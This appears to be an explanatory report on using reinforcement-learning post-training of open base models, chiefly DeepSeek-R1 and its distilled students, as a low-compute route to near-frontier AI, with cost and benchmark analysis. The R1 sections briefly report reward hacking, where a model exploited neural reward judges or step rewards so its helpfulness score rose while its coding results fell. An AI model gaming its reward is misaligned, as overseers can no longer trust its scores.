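# Reinforcement-learning post-training on open base models as a low-compute path to near-frontier AI

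## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement-learning post-training on open base models lets a developer build a capable language model without paying for the most expensive stage of training. The developer downloads a model that another company has already trained on trillions of words, and trains it further until it can reason through problems step by step. The method drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that turning the existing DeepSeek-V3 into R1 cost around $1 million in chip time. For governments outside the United States and China, this raised the possibility that a country with a thousand or so AI chips, too few to train a leading model from scratch, could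 finish one that somebody else had started.

### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. A program splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for about 55 days. The resulting model is called a base model. It has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but without further training it continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably answer questions.

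All later training counts as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and an automatic check, such as comparison with a known solution or a unit test for code, marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the better rollouts in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. This works most directly where a machine can check the answer, which mostly means mathematics and programming. If every rollout on a problem fails, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem. That is why, according to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that is already strong.

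In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer fine-tunes a student model on that text instead of having it learn by trial and error. Some developers also do continued pretraining, in which they return to next-token prediction on new text, for example to add a national language.

All of these methods require access to the model's parameters. A closed model such as Claude or GPT runs on its maker's servers, where customers send their data and receive answers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware, keep their data in-house and train the model further, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* explains. However, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments, notes that most open-weight models come without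 full details of their training data or process. Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter.

"Base" is also used loosely. Strictly, a base model has only been pretrained, but makers have already post-trained many of the models that developers build on. In that case, part of the final model's reasoning ability was already present in the model the developer downloaded.

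### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the case for the low-compute route runs as follows:

1. Strong base models are free to take.
2. Post-training turns such a base into a reasoning model for a small share of the compute that pretraining took.
3. A modest national cluster can run that post-training.
4. The result is near-frontier.
5. New bases will keep coming as the frontier moves, so the country can repeat the exercise.

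A government that only wants a useful assistant in its own language needs little more than a decent base model and low-compute post-training. For the strategic claim to hold, the model must also come close to the best closed models, and its successor must do so again next year, when the best closed models will be better.

### Who makes the argument

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made an early version of this argument within a week of R1's release. DeepSeek had fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples curated with R1, and they had become strong reasoners. In *Import AI 397*, Clark (2025) concluded that the same treatment would turn almost any language model into a strong reasoner, and that making a very powerful model was fairly easy "if you have a good model to start with". He worried that governments would find such models hard to control, and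 was not proposing a national programme.

By 2026 a small literature on "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build and run AI under its own control, had taken up the idea. *Buy versus Build an LLM* rates tuning an open model as far more cost-efficient than training from scratch. *Typhoon-S* (2026) examines which post-training recipe could compete with frontier models on a university laboratory's resources, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) offers a recipe for adding Welsh to an open model as a template for other countries. In September 2026, after the Saudi firm Humain built an Arabic model on a Chinese base, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, as saying that Chinese open models let latecomer nations build sovereign models at a manageable cost.

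Some governments already back projects that build on open base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 build on an open base model, 17 train a model from scratch and 4 do both.

Many people who favour open base models do not promise near-frontier results. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises middle powers to adapt open models instead of building their own, and assumes that the frontier will stay with a few American and Chinese firms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests distillation as a cheaper option, but warns that relying on DeepSeek's or Meta's models may still be a form of dependence.

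The boldest statement of the argument comes from Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news firm. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B into what it calls a frontier model, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any stage. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time. The whole programme, including staff, experiments and expert fees, cost about $40 million. The company used continued pretraining, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. It avoided large-scale distillation on the ground that a student model can rarely surpass its teacher. *Thomson* presents this approach as a blueprint for other institutions.

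Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that a model built on someone else's base is not sovereign. They say that each new generation can start from the last, and that after a few rounds the reliance on the original base hardly matters. This reply depends on their claim that more large-scale pretraining no longer yields large improvements. If it still does, a line of models that never switches to a newly pretrained base will fall behind.

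### Who disputes it

The main objection, raised soon after R1's release, is that this low-compute path is temporary. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap. He attributed this to timing, since reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, every company was spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could for a while make good reasoning models if they started with a strong pretrained model. He expected it to pass quickly as companies increased spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

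Amodei sells closed models and was arguing for export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play R1 down, but part of his forecast has held up. Epoch AI, explaining why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, reports that reasoning post-training began as a small portion of total training compute and has scaled much faster than pretraining. Post-training took little compute in 2025, but that may not stay true for anyone who wants to keep up. In its analysis of R1, Epoch AI also judged that having a base model as good as V3 was "most of the difficulty". Developers who build on someone else's base model avoid that difficulty only as long as others keep releasing good ones for free.

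Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls the training costs circulating for R1 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 "wildly misleading". He accepts that the final run may have cost a few million dollars, but says frontier work also requires research experiments, coding agents running inside the laboratory, and much more pretraining and post-training than in 2025. He guesses that a coalition of middle powers would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips and $500 billion over four years to compete. That estimate is for a different project, a frontier laboratory built from nothing, and Leicht says he is no expert on chips. But his point about experiments also applies to the low-compute route, and Thomson's own accounts support it, since some $40 million went into a programme whose last run cost less than half a million.

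Critics also question the supply of open base models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on middle-power strategy, argues that open models will keep trailing the closed frontier and may stop being released. Frontier models now cost billions to develop, and companies that give the weights away struggle to recover that money. The leading closed companies also have the user data and exclusive deals for training environments on which reinforcement learning increasingly depends. Chavez saw Meta and Alibaba becoming less open, although by July 2026, as the Atlantic Council reports, Alibaba was again promising an open flagship model.

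### Counting the compute

Much of this quarrel is about amounts. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and a short rule gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about 2, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about 4. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token. Its pretraining therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes somewhat more compute per token, because the model has to generate its rollouts before it can train on them.

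A fair yardstick for a modest national cluster is 1,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, available for 30 days. That is 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at Epoch AI's assumed rate of $2 an hour. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that, the cluster can perform 720,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 10²⁴ FLOP, in 30 days.

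DeepSeek's figures provide a check on this estimate. V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 720,000 hours would yield about 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But 40% utilization is a generous assumption for reinforcement learning, because chips often sit partly idle while generating text token by token. At 10%, the same hours would yield only 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Because FLOP estimates depend so heavily on assumed utilization, GPU-hours are the safer unit when a developer publishes them.

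The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is Grok 4, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but cautions that its figures rest on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The table also includes GPT-4, taken from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

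| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Months on the yardstick cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick cluster, 30 days | 1 × 10²⁴ | 720,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | not given | about 20 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million (H100) | 340 to 500 |

(Grok 4's range arises because Epoch's two figures imply more work from each chip than 40% utilisation would give.)

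A cluster of this size could therefore pretrain a model like V3 in under four months. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, treats that scale as enough for a national model, though not a frontier one. *Typhoon-S* cites the fully open OLMo 3, whose developers used a cluster of similar size, 1,024 H100s, for several months at a cost of $2.75 million. Training Grok 4 would occupy the yardstick cluster for about 28 years, even on the lower estimate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that figure per month, whereas the yardstick cluster would need nearly two years for one such run.

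No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest runs may well be larger than Grok 4's, though a better model sometimes takes less compute, as GPT-5 did. More compute also doesn't reliably make a model more capable. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

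### What counts as near-frontier

A model is near-frontier if it is within a few months' progress of the best closed models on broad tests. One such test is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a broad index measures how close a model is to other models, not whether it is fit for a job. In November, Epoch AI tested the two leaders' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own office, and neither met its standard for an employee.

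A mathematics score does not show how capable a model is across other subjects, because mathematics suits RLVR best. Its answers are easy to check, so a developer can train a model on mathematics at scale until it matches the leading models there, while it still lags on work that no program can grade. Amodei noted in 2025 that the gains from reinforcement learning were on certain objectively measurable tasks, including mathematics and coding contests. Even the leading models are uneven, as Astra holds the record on the mathematical version of Epoch's index, at 170, but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

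Chen and colleagues report that Thomson, for example, scores 94.0% in mathematics, well above the 85.9% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In coding, it scores 39.9%, while Sonnet 5 scores 57.4%. Thomson's strength in mathematics came from its base model, Qwen3.5, which already scored 94.9% before Thomson Reuters trained it further.

Thomson's overall average is 78.5%, one point below Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. But 13 of the 24 tests behind that average cover law, tax and journalism, the fields Thomson Reuters was training it for. On the nine general tests, Thomson averages 76.7%, a real gain for the money over its base's 73.5%, but below Opus 4.8's 78.7%. Opus 4.8 was also no longer the frontier by then. In mid-July, the Atlantic Council found that only Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 were ahead of Kimi K3 on the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial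 Analysis. Yet on the 24-test average, Kimi K3 scores almost three points below Thomson.

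## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on an existing base and its cost

DeepSeek-R1 started the argument, and DeepSeek has published enough for outsiders to follow both the method and the cost. The company built R1 through post-training alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released with the model in January 2025, describes the work. A peer-reviewed account published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the training settings. Its supplement gives the costs and describes several approaches that the researchers tried and abandoned.

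### How GRPO works

The training algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training. One round of GRPO goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program scores each rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
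3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping limit and a penalty for drift restrain the change.

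If rollout i has the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

| Rollouts | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Each correct rollout therefore has three times the weight of each wrong one. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct rollout would have received +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct rollout thus counts for more on a hard problem, where few rollouts succeed.

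In the fourth step, the algorithm looks for parameters that maximize

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models differ slightly because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times.

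The clip function treats any ρᵢ above 1 + ε as 1 + ε, and any below 1 − ε as 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a correct rollout that has become 50% more probable is counted as only 20% more probable, so raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. Guo and colleagues set ε at 10 for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, so a correct rollout could become eleven times as probable before the limit applied. The lower limit was then −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping only limited increases. They warn that a lower ε removes the learning signal for many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

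Dᵢ is the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model in training:

Dᵢ = x − ln x − 1, where x = (probability under the reference model) / (probability under the current model)

The penalty is zero when the two models give a rollout the same probability. If the rollout has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model, x is 0.5 and Dᵢ is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which reduces this to only about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73. The team also replaced the reference model with the newest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the model could change greatly over the whole run.

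GRPO's main advantage is that it saves memory and compute. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is also hard to make when the model may revise its reasoning later in the answer. GRPO replaces it with the group's average reward. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that, on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at PPO's usual settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO therefore learned only slightly better than a well-tuned PPO, but it needed less hardware and fewer trial runs, which matters more to a developer with 1,000 chips than to one with 100,000.

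### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

The team first applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, without any supervised fine-tuning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They suspected that training on human-written solutions would limit the model to human ways of reasoning. They prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another, without telling it how to reason.

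The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags, the tag reward is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the advantages. The team relied on automatic checks rather than a neural network that judges reasoning, because in long training runs a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

The supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The science questions were multiple-choice, and the team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout cost about four cents, based on DeepSeek's cost figures.

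Guo and colleagues tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Human contestants averaged 37.8%.

The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was, because a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions. The V3 assistant, built on the same base, scored 39.2%. But that isn't a clean baseline either, because DeepSeek trained the assistant partly on the output of an R1-series model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning created the new ability or brought out one that V3 already had.

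Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90% over the full training run.

R1-Zero's responses also grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Some of that rise may reflect longer responses, but "wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.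 Some of the gain therefore came from letting the model write more, which also increases the compute needed for every later answer.

R1-Zero worked poorly as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response. It was also worse at following instructions than V3-Base, the model it was trained from. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, while V3-Base scored 58.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for the V3 assistant.

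### From R1-Zero to R1

To fix these defects, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero to produce some of the first training data:

1. Cold start. The team had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems and kept the rollouts that were correct and readable. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational first-person style, and the team fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. The *Nature* article calls this checkpoint Dev1.
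2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning. This stage used GRPO with rule-based rewards, as R1-Zero's training had, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores, but the team kept it for readability. The result was Dev2.
3. Second fine-tuning. The team sampled many answers from the checkpoint that the reinforcement-learning stage had produced and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly from V3's own fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. This gave Dev3. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train its distilled models.
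4. Reinforcement learning on everything. For 1,700 steps, the team combined the rule-based rewards for reasoning with neural reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. It used those neural models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

The scores at each checkpoint show what each stage contributed. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

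| Test (%) | V3 assistant | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

In mathematics, R1-Zero was already within two points of the final model. The cold start lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the later stages recovered those points. The longer pipeline mostly made the model more usable, which required human annotators, a large set of ordinary examples and trained reward models. A country that copied only the well-known part of the method, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, would get something like R1-Zero.

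Fine-tuning itself took little compute. The 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and the team trained on them two or three times. At V3's pretraining rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, three passes would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, or under two and a half hours on the yardstick cluster.

### How R1 compared with o1

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and o1 scored 79.2%. On the programming contest site Codeforces, R1's estimated rating was 2,029 and o1's was 2,061. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

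Questions from the 2024 AIME could have leaked into V3's training data, since DeepSeek's filter removed matching passages but could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1, so R1's mathematical gains were largely real.

On Chatbot Arena, a broader test in which people compare anonymous answers from two models, R1 tied for first place on 24 January 2025 after the site adjusted for style. By that standard, R1 was near-frontier at release. It was weaker on knowledge, scoring 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 47.0% for o1. It also improved less in software engineering than in mathematics, scoring 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.0% for the V3 assistant. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to doing little reinforcement learning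 on software engineering tasks, because testing a change to a large program takes a long time.

These scores are now out of date. By 2026, Qwen3.5, the open model Thomson Reuters built on, scored 94.9% in mathematics, though on different tests.

### The bill for R1

DeepSeek calculates its costs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The V3 rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the R1 rows from the supplement. The last column converts GPU-hours to days on the yardstick cluster, which provides 24,000 GPU-hours a day.

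| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost | Days on the yardstick cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 111 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 5 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 116 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 4.2 |
| R1, creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.7 |
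| R1, total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 6.1 |

Training R1 therefore took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. A month on the yardstick cluster would provide almost five times the GPU-hours needed for the whole R1 sequence, enough to allow for several failed attempts.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 chips, which the supplement writes as "64\*8". Some press accounts give 648, probably from a copy that lost the asterisk. The training times confirm the count of 512. R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours, and 512 × 198 is 101,376, which matches the 101,000 GPU-hours in DeepSeek's table. R1's own training took about 80 hours, and 512 × 80 is 40,960, which matches the table's 41,000. With 648 chips, the two runs would have taken about 128,000 and 52,000 GPU-hours.

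The running time has also caused confusion. A Reuters report, carried by CTV News as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, correctly gives 512 chips but mentions only the 80 hours spent training R1 itself, which cost $82,000. Most of the other $212,000 went on R1-Zero, whose cost belongs in the total because R1's first training examples came from it.

The figures are DeepSeek's own. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the *Nature* referees got the team to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it used. Referees don't repeat a training run of this size, however. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost around $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's total. That would be 500,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on the yardstick cluster. At either cost, a modest national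 cluster could have run R1's post-training.

### What the bill leaves out

The $294,000 covers chip time for the runs that led directly to R1. It excludes the base model, V3, which at $5.6 million is the largest omission with a known price. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that other estimates for V3 run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, depending on what the estimator counts.

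DeepSeek also gives no GPU-hours for its earlier experiments. It tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia A100 chips, before moving to V3. It had first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful gains on AIME, and then on models of 32 billion and 230 billion, which did improve. It also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but this invited reward hacking and took too much compute for what it gained. Another method searched through partial answers in the way that DeepMind's AlphaGo searched through moves. It failed to produce steady improvement because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a board game. A newcomer can avoid some of these failures by reading about them, but will have others.

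The cost figure also excludes staff. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. Separate people or groups worked on the algorithm, the rewards for mathematics and programming, the data, and the software that ran training on 512 chips. That software had to generate rollouts, score them and update the model in turn on the same chips, moving each network out of memory to make room for the next. The figure leaves out the human annotators who rewrote and checked reasoning examples as well.

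The $5.6 million total for V3 has similar gaps. V3's developers state that it excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also can't include the cost of training the R1-series model whose output they used to train the V3 assistant, because all of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours and R1-Zero alone took twenty times that.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis compares quoting the V3 figure as the model's cost to treating one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. It notes that multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory V3 needs, took a team several months to develop. SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history at well over $500 million. This outside estimate isn't the cost of V3 or R1, because the same chips served many projects, but it gives a better idea of the organization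 behind a $294,000 run than the run's price does.

### V3 was within reach too

In raw hours, training V3 and R1 together would occupy the yardstick cluster for only four months. By that measure, V3 contradicts the usual argument's assumption that a modest cluster can post-train a strong base but can't pretrain one.

Observers in December 2024 did not expect this. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models of this quality were supposed to need clusters of around 16,000 GPUs. Willison also noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times V3's total. V3's mixture-of-experts design explains most of the difference. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion. Llama therefore needed eleven times as many operations, which matches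 the gap in hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which studies how far AI could progress without more compute, also credits V3's attention design and lower-precision arithmetic, and mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. An independent calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports them, at least for the final run. Based on V3's size and training data, it predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

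So if chip-hours were the only constraint, a government that could have turned V3 into R1 could also have trained V3 by keeping the cluster for four months instead of one week. Downloading V3 would mainly have saved it the work that came before the final run, including designing the architecture, cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of text and writing the software that made training efficient. It would also have avoided the risk of a failed run. V3's developers report that they never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, but a first attempt elsewhere would probably go less smoothly. A team that got half as much work from each chip and had to start again halfway through would need almost a year.

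DeepSeek's experience suggests that the chip-hours used in a final training run are a poor guide to how many chips a laboratory needs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Yet V3's final run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. DeepSeek presumably wanted more chips for experiments, for serving users and for larger models.

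A cluster of 1,000 chips could pretrain a base like V3 in four months, but it would need 28 years or more for a run the size of Grok 4's. A country with that many chips would have to rely on someone else's pretraining for a base on that scale.

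## The R1 distillations: training smaller open models on a stronger model's reasoning

A country that builds on an open base model reuses another developer's pretraining. With distillation, it can reuse the reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it released six smaller distilled models alongside R1. It built four on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama, and ran no reinforcement learning on any of the six.

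### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek trained the student models on the same roughly 800,000 examples it had made for R1's second fine-tuning stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 395,000 of these are mathematics problems, averaging 6,100 tokens, and 211,000 are programming tasks, averaging 7,400. Another 178,000 are general requests, such as creative writing, and are much shorter. Science and logic make up the rest.

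Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on the teacher's answers. For each token in an answer, the program checks what probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote, and calculates

loss = −ln(probability of the teacher's token)

The loss is 1.39 if the student gave that token a 25% chance, and 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance. The program adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including the passages where the teacher checks a result or abandons an approach.

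Three passes through the examples total 13 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter (32B) student on them takes 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,700 H100-hours at 40% utilization. Training all six students would take around 7,000 GPU-hours, or seven hours on the yardstick cluster.

### Results by size and family

GPQA Diamond, in the table below, is a set of 198 science questions at doctoral level. All scores are percentages for a single attempt.

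| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
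| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student came within about seven points of R1 in mathematics and nine in science and programming. Most of the gain from size came below 14B, and going from 14B to 32B added only three points on AIME. Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points, but it scored 16 points lower on GPQA. A small model can apparently learn to work through contest problems even if it is too small to store the knowledge that science questions require.

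Qwen students did slightly better in mathematics than Llama students of similar or larger size, while the 70B Llama student was best in science. These figures don't isolate the effect of the model family, because the two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, and the 70B Llama student started from one that Meta had already post-trained. DeepSeek reported results for the students only in mathematics, science and programming, so those results can't establish that any student was near-frontier on broad tests.

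### Why distillation beat reinforcement learning at 32B

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level through reinforcement learning alone. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B student, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, only matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

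| Model (32B) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The likeliest reason is that R1 had already found reasoning that the smaller model rarely produces. GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the student's own rollouts. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one correct rollout is

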